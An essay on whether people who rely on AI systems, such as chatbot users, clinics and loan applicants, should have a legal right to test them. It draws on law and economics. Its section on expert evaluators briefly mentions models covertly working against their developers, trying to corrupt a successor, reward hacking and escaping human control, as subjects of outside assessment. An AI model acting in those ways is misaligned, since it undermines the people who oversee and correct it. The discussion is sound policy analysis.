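# Should end users have a right to test the AI systems they rely on?

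## What testing an AI system means, and what a right to test would add

A right to test an AI system would entitle the people who rely on it to send it trial inputs and see the outputs. Most of them have no other way to examine it. A bank customer or a patient cannot read the code of the model that scores a loan or flags an X-ray, its training data, or its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and few would learn much from them anyway. People can already try out some kinds of AI system much more freely than others, so a legal right would change a great deal for some people and very little for others.

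Several parties have a stake in a right to test. The developer is the company that builds an AI model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work, such as a bank or a hospital. An end user is a person or organisation that uses a system someone else made. An affected person is the subject of a decision that a system helps to make, and may never use the system. One party can have more than one of these roles.

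### Three cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) starts with an algorithmic system that has rejected a woman's loan application. The lender explains that she has too little credit history and too much debt for her income. The lender is the deployer here, and she is an affected person. She filled in a form, and the lender ran its model on it. Stewart points out that the applicant cannot check whether the system assessed her data accurately, find out whether different figures would have changed the outcome, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

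Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine she has just started is an end user who deals with the system directly. Many people do the same. In polling by West Health-Gallup, 18% of respondents had asked an AI tool about the side effects of medication in the past 30 days. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health-related reason, and 22% to get information about treatments. Of the health users, 95% called the information at least somewhat helpful. That figure indicates how far people rely on chatbots, but it doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

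Suppose a small clinic buys a tool that takes a chest X-ray and returns a score for the likelihood of pneumonia. The clinic is an end user because another company made the tool, but it is also the deployer in relation to its patients, who are affected persons. Staff can run the tool on any image they have, including old X-rays for which they already know the diagnosis. But suppose the software also files every result in a patient's record, the vendor charges per image, and the licence forbids customers from publishing performance figures. The clinic would then find the tool awkward to test, even though staff can operate it all day.

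### From a single query to a test interface

A query is one input to a system together with the output it returns. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) asked two public chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, four questions about each of 20 cancer drugs from a patient's perspective. They asked each question three times, each in a fresh conversation, for a total of 480 queries. Gemini refused nine of its 240. It refused one question all three times, and for four others it answered some of the identical repeats and refused the rest. These mixed results illustrate why one query is a weak test of a system whose output varies. The answers date from June 2024 and the models have since been replaced by newer ones, so the results don't show how today's chatbots handle such questions.

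Repeating a test does not always reveal variation. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, a study of dosing advice for older patients with weak kidneys, found no significant difference between results at two points in time. But different chatbots' results on the study's own quality score ranged from −19.0% to 95.2%. A patient in that situation would have learned more by asking a second chatbot than by asking the first one again.

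Anyone who can run trials like these has black-box access, meaning they can send queries and see outputs without seeing the model's code, weights or data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) add that the tester must be able to choose the queries. They note that ordinary use of ChatGPT or Google Search already amounts to black-box access. So the person asking about her medicine has it, and the clinic has it with conditions. The loan applicant does not have it, even though the lender ran a query about her. Her one input was her own financial history, and she saw the decision and the reasons given for it.

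*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that rigorous audits need both white-box access, the unrestricted ability to observe a system's internal workings, and outside-the-box access, which supplies contextual information about the system. A user's right to test would require much less access. Under Stewart's proposal, the applicant would see scores, confidence intervals and percentiles, but not the model's internals or training data.

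The applicant lacks a test interface, which is a way to send made-up inputs to the system actually in use without affecting any real decision or record. Because the inputs are openly made up, she could enter her own application with half the debt without lying to anyone. The test has to use the system that refused her because a demonstration copy or a later version might treat her differently. Stewart would therefore require organisations to run the tests on the version that made the decision. Because nothing goes on file, the clinic could run a hundred old X-rays without adding spurious results to patients' records. An ordinary chat window already comes close to being a test interface, since anyone can invent a patient and ask questions on that patient's behalf. It falls short only because the developer can replace the model between one week's questions and the next.

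### A freedom to test, and a claim to the means of testing

"A right to test" can mean that nobody may stop or punish a person for testing, or that somebody must provide the means to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms for this difference. A person has a *privilege* to do something, such as drive with a licence, if she has no duty not to do it. She has a *claim* on another party if that party has a duty to her, as an employer has a duty to pay an employee her wages.

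Freedom to test begins with what Hohfeld called a privilege, which means that the user breaks no duty when she sends trial inputs. A privilege alone is weak protection, because a chatbot user would have no complaint if the developer closed her account for testing. To be worth having, the freedom would also need a claim and an *immunity*. The claim would require the company not to interfere, which would rule out bans and lawsuits. The immunity would mean that the company could not change the user's rights or duties. Without it, the company could ban testing in its terms of service, and the user would take on a duty not to test when she clicked "accept". Such terms exist. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that their policies often discourage outside testing. It proposes a safe harbour, a promise that good-faith testers who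 keep to stated conditions will not face a lawsuit or a ban.

A claim to a test interface would require more of the company, which would have to build an interface, or at least open an existing one, and keep it running. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, this is a positive right, an entitlement to some good or service, while a right against interference is a negative right. The distinction is less sharp in practice because the state has to pay for courts and regulators to enforce either kind.

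The two rights would have quite different effects in the three cases. The person asking about medicines mainly needs the freedom to test. She can already ask as many trial questions as her account allows, and she runs into trouble only if she tests in a way that the developer's terms forbid. A claim to an interface would add refinements, such as notice of which version of the model she is using.

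The loan applicant, by contrast, would gain almost nothing from a freedom to test, because she has no direct access to the model. She could query it only by submitting another real application, and inventing figures on that application would mean making false statements to a lender. She would gain more from a claim to an interface, which would let her submit her own details, changing one at a time, and see which changes affected her score.

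The clinic could benefit from both a freedom to test and a claim to an interface. The freedom would remove the licence term that stops it from publishing its findings. The claim would require the vendor to provide a mode for testing old X-rays without leaving any trace in the records, and perhaps to waive the fee for them.

*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, makes much the same distinction for researchers. They can probe public-facing systems without special access, but fuller assurance that a system is trustworthy will often require the company's cooperation. The agency adds that input and output data may be enough to tell whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes.

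### How testing differs from explanation, audit and the regulatory sandbox

People can easily mistake several existing arrangements for a right to test, because these arrangements let someone outside the development team learn about an AI system or let someone on the team experiment.

A right to explanation, which European law grants in some form, entitles people to be told how an automated decision about them was made, but the company chooses what to tell them. Stewart contrasts this with contestation, in which the affected person directs the inquiry on the working assumption that the decision may be wrong. The company still directs the inquiry when it gives a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to differ in the person's data for the decision to change. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she earned $5,000 more. The lender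 chose to vary income, so if she suspects that her postcode or age counted against her, she can find out only by running a query of her own.

An audit is a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. Cen and Alur sort auditors by who engages them: internal auditors belong to the organisation, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, have neither tie. Information about a system as a whole mostly goes to these auditors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists regulators and auditors as the readers of a system's documentation, and the person affected by a decision and whoever rules on her case as the readers of an explanation of that decision. Audits also evaluate the system rather than her individual case. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit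 of automated hiring tools and a public summary of the result. In Stewart's example, a rejected applicant who reads in that summary that a tool has a 3% disparate impact (a difference in how it treats groups) still does not know whether it treated her properly.

Auditing and testing can still overlap. If the clinic runs two hundred old X-rays through its tool and counts the errors against a standard set in advance, it has carried out a small audit. This is also testing by an end user, because the clinic relies on the tool and decides for itself what to try.

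The regulatory sandbox is the furthest from a user's right. In the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces it, a sandbox is a controlled framework in which an authority lets providers, or prospective providers, develop, train, validate and test their own innovative systems under supervision. It gives the clinic or the loan applicant nothing to query. Each member state should have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. Stewart calls the applicant's proposed tool a "sandboxed testing interface", but uses the word in its ordinary software sense of an environment isolated from live operations.

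### Who would hold the right

A right limited to end users would cover the chatbot user and the clinic but not the loan applicant, because she doesn't use the model that scores her. If the lender that refused her had bought the model from another company, the lender would be the end user and would hold the right. To cover people in her position, a right to test must also name affected persons as holders.

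Who holds the right also affects when they can use it. An end user has reason to test before relying on a system and again after each update, so the clinic would want access before it signs the contract. Under Stewart's scheme, an affected person gains the right only after an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part. The person then has 30 days to request access and may make up to 50 queries. Someone who was only thinking of applying for a loan would have no right to test.

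Either kind of rights holder might prefer to have someone else do the testing. NTIA names workers and unions among the affected parties who need appropriate access, and a union could test a hiring or scheduling tool for all its members at once. A patients' association could do the same with chatbots. For fraud detection and national security, Stewart would give affected people access only through licensed representatives. Some existing law gives rights to a much wider group. Under the AI Act, any person or entity may lodge a complaint, whether or not they are affected, as Tech Policy Press' *Europe Is Looking to Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* notes, but nobody has to investigate or answer it.

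## Arguments of principle for and against testing by users

Whether anyone in these three cases should have a right to test is partly a question of principle, which people can debate without first measuring how well users test. Some arguments concern buyers and contracts, so they apply to the chatbot user and the clinic. Others concern fairness to people whom a system judges, such as the loan applicant.

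### Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to illustrate a basic problem of markets in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know whether their cars are sound, but buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so they offer no more than an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and offers fall with it. If AI products work the same way, a developer that spends money on making a medical chatbot more accurate can't charge more for it, because customers can't see the difference. If so, buyers should be able to test before they pay, which would also benefit developers of good products.

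Buyers learn the quality of many goods by using them. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni described what they called credence qualities, which a buyer can't readily judge even after use. A patient whose surgeon removes her appendix feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased. Much AI advice is like this. If the woman with the new medicine asks a chatbot whether she can take a painkiller with it, follows the answer and feels fine a week later, she still doesn't know whether the answer was right or she was lucky.

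But if she can't recognise a right answer when she relies on it, she may not recognise one in a test either, because testing gives her more outputs but no correct answers to compare them with. She can look for inconsistency, as Sametinger and colleagues did when they repeated identical questions to Gemini, since two contradictory answers can't both be right. Or she can use cases with established answers, which the clinic has in its old X-rays but she probably doesn't have. The argument from market information is therefore stronger for the clinic than for her.

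Testing is also only one of several remedies. Akerlof discussed guarantees, brand names and licensing, and a regulator could require a guarantee of accuracy instead of a test interface. But these remedies still depend on someone being able to tell when a product falls short, and buyers who test and publish their results would help with that.

The market argument doesn't apply to the loan applicant, because the lender buys the model, but it may apply to the lender. Van den Boom (2026), in *The right to game AI-systems*, cites research on insurers that buy their risk-scoring algorithms from other companies and no longer know whether there is a clear link between how people drive and what they pay. Such an insurer is an uninformed buyer, much like its customers.

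### Who pays for a wrong answer

Terms of service often leave users to catch errors. Under OpenAI's terms of use as of December 2024, users had to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it. According to the argument from risk, people who must catch errors and bear the losses from those they miss should have the means to look for them. The terms put both burdens on users, so by this argument users should be able to test the system.

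She can check each answer, as the terms ask, without testing anything. She can read the leaflet in the box or ring a pharmacist. But if she has to do that for every answer, she saves little by asking the chatbot. Testing in advance can show which answers need checking. For example, if the clinic runs its two hundred old X-rays and finds that the tool's mistakes cluster in patients with pacemakers, a radiologist can re-read those patients' images with particular care.

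Another possible response is to make the company liable for errors, so that the user no longer carries the risk. A legislature could also grant a right to test. Under liability, people receive compensation after they have been harmed, and usually only if they can show what went wrong, whereas testing beforehand may prevent the harm.

The argument from risk strongly supports the freedom to test, but gives weaker support for requiring companies to provide a testing interface. A company that tells customers to check its outputs has little ground for closing the accounts of those who do so systematically. Giving that advice doesn't oblige the company to build them a testing tool.

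### Probing a system in order to contest it

Van den Boom argues on different grounds that people should have a "right to game" automated systems that make decisions about them. Such systems set insurance premiums, rank treatments and filter job applications. People can't effectively contest these decisions without knowing their basis, and companies seldom tell them enough. A driver who asks why her premium went up will probably be told about broad categories, such as driving style and choice of route, but she needs to know which data counted and how heavily. If the official channels fail her, experimenting with the system is a reasonable way to find out. Van den Boom illustrates the argument with an imaginary insurance dashboard.

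Van den Boom presents this right as "a speculative legal artifact" meant to provoke debate, not as a draft law. It would apply only if the decision has high stakes or legal or economic significance, the system scores or classifies the person, and there is a public interest in fairness, reducing harm or preventing bias. A final condition concerns the company's claim to secrecy. Limited access may be justifiable if secrecy serves innovation, but the right applies if secrecy obscures inequality.

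That last condition is hard to apply, because finding out whether a trade secret hides unequal treatment requires examining how the system treats different people, which is what the right is meant to allow. A workable law would therefore need a default. Van den Boom leans towards openness wherever an algorithm is a gatekeeper to important interests, which in practice would require the company to justify withholding access.

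A bigger problem is that van den Boom uses "gaming" for conduct that ranges from honest experiment to deceit. Suppose a driver learns that hard braking raises her premium. If she brakes more gently from then on, she has become a safer driver and the insurer has lost nothing. If she drives gently only while the device in her car is recording, she has gamed the score in the usual sense, because it improves while her risk stays the same. Van den Boom concedes that some people would abuse what they learned. For example, claimants who know that an insurer investigates only claims above a certain amount may inflate small claims to just below it.

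A right to test can avoid part of this difficulty, because the inputs to a test interface are openly made up. The loan applicant could still use what she learns to lie on her next real application, but the lender can check her claims against payslips and bank statements. Where a company cannot verify what people tell it, the argument from contestation is weaker.

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who works on testing AI systems, has made a related argument in *WIRED* for a right to repair AI. Right-to-repair laws help owners repair their own phones and tractors. People have to find a fault before they can repair it, so a right to repair an AI system would be worth little without some right to test it.

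### Knowledge of one's own case

A system that does well on average can do badly on a particular kind of case. Users know which cases they will bring to it, while outside testers have to guess which ones matter. Staff at a clinic that treats many retired miners with scarred lungs have a reason to test the system on such patients, which a national tester may never think to do. Van den Boom similarly imagines welfare recipients and insured drivers as "civic auditors" who use their own experience to probe the systems that affect them.

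Users also work with the whole product, including the software around the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, on agents, which combine a model with other software to carry out tasks. Solaiman pointed out that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss how the surrounding software affects the result, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The clinic's tool likewise depends on the clinic's own scanner and settings, which the vendor's tests may not have included.

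Users may know their own circumstances without knowing the right answer for them. A woman starting a new medicine knows what else she takes and how well her kidneys work, but she doesn't know the correct dose. She can put the question to an AI system and have a pharmacist check the answer, but only if she is free to run the test and show the results to someone else. Testing by users is less help with faults that appear only across many people. A loan applicant who tests her own details might never discover that a model treats a whole neighbourhood unfairly, unless she changes the address or compares results with others.

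### Skill, time and false assurance

One objection to a right to test is that it would go unused or serve only a few enthusiasts, because most people lack the training and time to choose cases, repeat them, record the results and judge them. How far ordinary users have the skill is a question for experiments. Even if most of them lack it, a right can benefit people who never exercise it. If one clinic finds a fault and is allowed to publish it, every other clinic with the same tool can learn of it. The objection is stronger against a right to a testing interface, which the company has to pay for even if hardly anyone uses it, than against a freedom to test, which costs the company almost nothing if nobody uses it.

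Bad testing might be worse than none. If a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, and its errors are independent, someone who asks it ten questions has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no error. She might then trust it with a question that matters. An update can also make an old result worthless. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that even a professional audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and people's use of it keep changing.

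This is a serious objection, but people already form impressions of these systems without any right to test them. Nearly all the health users Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed were satisfied with what chatbots told them, and most had presumably run no tests. Deliberate testing at least includes questions that might expose the system's faults. It is also much better at finding faults than at ruling them out, since a single dangerous answer proves that the system can give one. Users who understood this would treat a failed test as a reason for caution and a passed one as weak evidence of safety.

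### Moving responsibility to the user

If people have a right to test a product, a company may blame them for not testing it. A court might agree that a patient who could have tested a chatbot's advice was careless to follow it without doing so. The right would then leave her worse off, especially if she couldn't realistically have run a useful test.

This outcome depends on how legislators write the law. They can state that a user's failure to test is no defence for the company and that a user who tests keeps all her claims. Companies that let outsiders examine their systems already say something similar. When Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models from the inside, it wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility. That statement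 concerns professional evaluators, and a patient could not rely on it in court.

It may be right to shift some responsibility to the clinic. The clinic chooses the tool, uses it on patients who had no say in the choice, and has the staff and old X-rays to check it. A law could reasonably require more of a deployer with a real opportunity to test than of a patient with a phone.

### The owner's terms

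Companies own their systems, and owners can usually set the terms on which others use their property. Customers who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. If the state forces a company to accept trial queries, or to build an interface for them, it takes computing power and staff time that the company would have used for something else, and it may expose trade secrets.

The argument from consent fails for the loan applicant, who agreed to no terms with the developer of the model that scored her. It is stronger for the chatbot user, although she can't bargain over the terms and may find the same ones at other companies. The argument from secrecy is weaker than it appears, because a trial query returns the same kind of output that the company already gives customers. Thousands of queries may reveal more, including enough to copy the model, which is a reason to cap their number. A company's right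 to its own computing power is a reason to charge heavy testers or limit free tests. Neither argument supports a ban on all testing. Ownership isn't a complete answer in consumer law either, since sellers have many duties they didn't choose.

### Leaving it to experts

One argument against a right to test is that users should leave testing to experts. It depends on two premises, that experts have skills and access that users lack, and that they examine the things users depend on. If both are true, a right for users adds little, and money for user testing would do more good if it paid for more experts.

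The claim about skill and access has good support. Brundage and colleagues call assessments of public products "valuable but insufficient". They propose audits by independent experts who can see model internals, training processes and governance records, and can interview staff. Some risks never show up in the product on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Customers cannot detect that by questioning a chatbot.

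The claim that experts look into what users depend on is more doubtful, and it can be tested against the arrangements of late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes, and its access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. A month later, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's description of what each will do, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), includes work on reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its trainers wanted.

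| Assessor | What it examines | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
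| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring systems, is planned | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and bars results on models used only internally |
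| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Goodfire will publish findings as it goes, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These assessors will see much that no user could. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. But OpenAI has kept considerable control over what the assessors see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can ask for more access during their six weeks and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves which staff take part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than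 that. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

A company can restrict an evaluator and still let it tell the public about the restrictions. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and may tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Readers of such a notice learn that evidence is missing but still can't examine it.

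Relying on experts' private judgment is a particular concern while their methods are immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence itself to be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgments whose basis is hidden.

Who pays the evaluator also matters. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. Anthropic pays Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company has said pooled or government funding would be better.

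None of these projects would show the woman whether a chatbot's advice about her medicine is right. Transluce's work on deception and manipulation comes closest, but it assesses OpenAI's tests for those behaviours, and she is more likely to encounter an unintentional error about a drug. METR's list of publications up to November 2026 includes reviews of sabotage risk, companies' internal monitoring and new models before release, but no title about medical advice, hiring or credit. An earlier METR pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered AI agents that four developers used internally. These priorities are sensible for people who fear a loss of control over AI, but they leave others to check a product's everyday accuracy.

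Wider audits could fill some of the gap. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors look at errors that harm users, and they mention false medical information as a failure developers need to prevent. But their proposal concerns "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose ones within a year of the state of the art. A lender's credit-scoring model or a small vendor's X-ray tool would normally fall outside it.

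Developers' pledges to the White House are unlikely to close the remaining gap in testing. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessors as a way of keeping that promise. But an assessor who works inside a developer would not examine how a lender's model scored one applicant.

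Users could also choose their own delegates. A patients' association or a union could hire a pharmacist or a statistician to test on its members' behalf. That would answer the objection about skill while keeping the benefit of local knowledge. But the pharmacist would need the same protection from bans as any other user, and a statistician testing a scheduling tool would need the employer or the vendor to give her access. This kind of delegation depends on a right to test, which users would exercise through someone else.

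## Laws that let people test products and software they use

A patients' association that hires a pharmacist to test chatbots does for AI what consumer groups have long done for cars and washing machines. Lawmakers and courts have already dealt with such testing in consumer law, software copyright and housing discrimination. Their rules differ on who may test and what sellers may not forbid, but hardly any require sellers to help.

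### Reviews that a manufacturer dislikes

The American organisation Consumer Reports, formerly Consumers Union, has tested products independently since 1936 and now tests AI products too. It needed no special right to do this. Anyone who buys a loudspeaker, for example, can test its sound as she likes, and the manufacturer can object only to what she publishes.

In May 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* wrote that instruments heard through the Bose 901 loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued for product disparagement, meaning a false statement that harms a product's reputation. After a 19-day trial, the judge found the phrase false because the engineer who ran the listening test had heard the sound move only back and forth along the wall. The judge also held that Bose was a public figure and so had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the magazine knew the statement was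 false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The judge thought Bose had proved actual malice, since an intelligent engineer could not have believed that "about the room" meant "along the wall".

In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with an appeals court that Bose had not proved that Consumers Union knowingly or recklessly published a false statement in its review of a Bose speaker. The engineer who tested the speaker had defended his wording unconvincingly at trial, but that didn't prove he had noticed the error when the article came out.

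By that standard, a clinic that published an honest count of its X-ray tool's errors but got a figure wrong would probably not have to pay damages. But the Supreme Court never directly decided whether the actual malice standard applies to criticism of products, because Bose did not contest the standard on appeal, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out. A small vendor also might not count as a public figure. And Consumers Union did not finally win until fourteen years after its review, by which time most clinics would have given up.

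### Contracts that forbid reviews

Suing a reviewer is slow and uncertain, so a seller may prefer to make customers promise not to publish anything. The U.S. *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* made many such promises void. A seller cannot use a standard-form contract to stop an individual customer from publishing a review, a "performance assessment" or a similar analysis of its goods or services, or to penalize her for doing so. Offering a contract with such a term is also unlawful, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue the seller.

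If the woman with the new medicine asks a chatbot the same question thirty times and posts a tally of the answers, she has probably made a performance assessment. But the Act protects only what she publishes, so the developer can still close her account if its terms forbid automated queries and she used a script to send hers. It is also unclear whether the Act covers free accounts, because it defines a form contract as one that a company uses in selling or leasing goods or services. Sellers can still forbid customers to disclose trade secrets, although a developer would struggle to argue that answers it gives to any customer who asks are secret.

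The Act gives the clinic less protection because it covers individuals who had no meaningful opportunity to negotiate, and a clinic that buys software as a business probably doesn't count as an individual. The loan applicant can say publicly that the lender refused her, but she has no test results to publish.

### Bans on publishing benchmarks

The licence term that stops the clinic from publishing performance figures is known as a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) reports that DeWitt and two colleagues tested several databases in 1982 and published the results, which showed that Oracle's product was very slow. DeWitt recalled that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of the department and demanded that the university fire DeWitt. The university refused, but database companies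 soon began to forbid customers to publish benchmarks (standardised performance tests), though IBM still had no such clause in 2002. In *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause*, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy called these bans a major impediment to database research.

A New York court considered a ban of this kind in *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc* (2003). Network Associates sold McAfee security software, and its disks and download page told customers that they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. In July 1999 an online magazine, Network World Fusion, reviewed six firewall programs, including one from Network Associates, although the company had apparently refused permission. The product did badly, and the company protested, quoting the restriction. The state's attorney general investigated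 and took the company to court.

The attorney general won, but on narrow grounds. The company had listed the ban among "rules and regulations", while the licence in the box, which was presented as the entire agreement, contained no such ban. Customers could therefore conclude that some law outside the contract prohibited reviews. The judge found this wording deceptive and ordered the company to stop using it. She also ordered it to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before introducing any other restriction on publishing tests. But as FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) points out, she did not declare such bans unenforceable in themselves. The clinic's vendor put its ban openly in the licence, so this ruling does little to help the clinic.

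Software companies defended the bans by arguing that reviewers might test an outdated version or the wrong one. Network Associates replaced its clause with a request that testers first check with the company that they had the current version. The concern is reasonable and applies even more to AI systems that change from month to month. But testers can address it by stating which version they used and when, so the company doesn't need a veto.

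The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a law proposed for American states to adopt, would have gone further than the New York court. Under a 2002 amendment, a licence for generally available software could not stop an end user from discussing the software publicly in otherwise lawful ways. When FindLaw's article appeared, only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the act, and critics doubted that the amendment would protect magazine reviewers.

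In *Transparency in benchmarking*, Dicken announces that the database company PlanetScale is dropping its ban on comparative benchmarks, and says many cloud companies still restrict them. PlanetScale's customers may now publish test results if they use a fair and transparent method and disclose everything others need to repeat the test. In return, PlanetScale may benchmark the customers' products and publish the results. Small Datum (2020) found a similar reciprocal condition in Amazon's cloud terms. The clinic could easily accept terms like PlanetScale's, since it has no software for the vendor to test. But a vendor that grants permission in its terms of service can usually withdraw it by revising them.

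### The European right to test software

European law gives software users a right to test that companies cannot remove by contract. Article 5(3) of *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) lets anyone with a right to use a copy of a computer program "observe, study or test the functioning of the program" to determine the ideas and principles behind it, without the copyright owner's permission. The user must do this while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program in ways she is entitled to. Article 8 voids contract terms that contradict this right, so in Hohfeld's terms she has an immunity as well as a privilege to test. The UK has an equivalent rule in its copyright statute.

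The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how far this right extends in *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012). SAS Institute sold statistical analysis software, and its customers wrote their own programs in the SAS language. World Programming saw a market for alternative software that could run those programs. It bought copies of the SAS "Learning Edition", studied how the software behaved, and wrote a rival system designed to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, all without seeing SAS's source code. However, to install the Learning Edition, it had to accept a click-through licence that allowed only non-production use, and the English court that referred the case had found that some of its use fell outside the licence.

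The Court first concluded that copyright in a program covers its code but not its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. It reasoned that protecting functionality would let companies monopolise ideas. World Programming had therefore not infringed the copyright in the program merely by studying, observing and testing it to reproduce its functionality.

The Court then held that a copyright owner cannot use a licence to stop a licensee from working out a program's underlying ideas, as long as the licensee performs only acts that the licence permits, plus the loading and running needed to use the program, and does not infringe the owner's exclusive rights. Mondaq's *A Matter of Expression* interprets this to mean that the limit to non-production purposes was void. The Court's wording is more cautious, because it still refers to acts that the licence covers. Even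 so, the Court upheld the testing right for a company whose declared aim was to compete with the product it tested. A right for users of AI systems could be narrower, for instance by excluding people who test a model to copy it.

World Programming worked with the copies of SAS Institute's software it had bought. SAS Institute did not have to help, for example by explaining the software, supplying test data or keeping an old version available.

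Article 5(3) also doesn't clearly cover the clinic's test. Measuring how often a tool misses pneumonia is not obviously an attempt to determine "ideas and principles", although a court might accept that measuring how a program responds to different images is a way of studying how it functions. And Article 5(3) doesn't mention publication, so a vendor could argue that Article 8 leaves in place a licence term that allows unlimited testing and bans only publishing the results.

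### Why a hosted chatbot may fall outside

The difficulty is greater when the software runs on someone else's computers. Suppose the vendor sells the same X-ray tool in two forms. One clinic installs it on its own machine, so it has a copy. Another uploads its images to the vendor's server and gets the scores back. LexisNexis' *Software as a service (SaaS) meaning* describes the second arrangement as one that gives the customer access rights but no copy of the software. Most people use chatbots this way too.

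Article 5(3) refers to the right to use "a copy", and the Court's ruling in the SAS case also concerns a person who has obtained one. The acts listed in the article are a problem too, because the vendor's server does the loading, running and storing, while the customer only sends an input. A lawyer for the second clinic could reply that a customer who sends an X-ray causes the program to run. She could also point to the directive's preamble, which mentions a person with a right to use a computer program without using the word "copy". Synodinou (2025), in *Navigating User Lawfulness in European Copyright Law*, notes that EU law describes lawful users inconsistently and without a clear meaning. But a preamble can't override the article it introduces, so the vendor has the stronger argument.

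A ruling on second-hand software supports the same conclusion. The EU's top court allowed people to resell some software licences, but the law firm Kingsley Napley concluded in *Second hand software* that the ruling did not cover subscribers to hosted software, because they don't acquire anything like transferable property.

A chatbot user probably doesn't need Article 5(3) to avoid infringing copyright, because she copies none of the developer's code when she types a question. But the terms of service may still ban testing. Article 8 voids only terms that contradict the directive's exceptions, so if the exception in Article 5(3) doesn't cover her, the ban remains valid unless some other law overrides it. A clinic could lose its protection in the same way just because the vendor moved the tool from the clinic's computer to the cloud.

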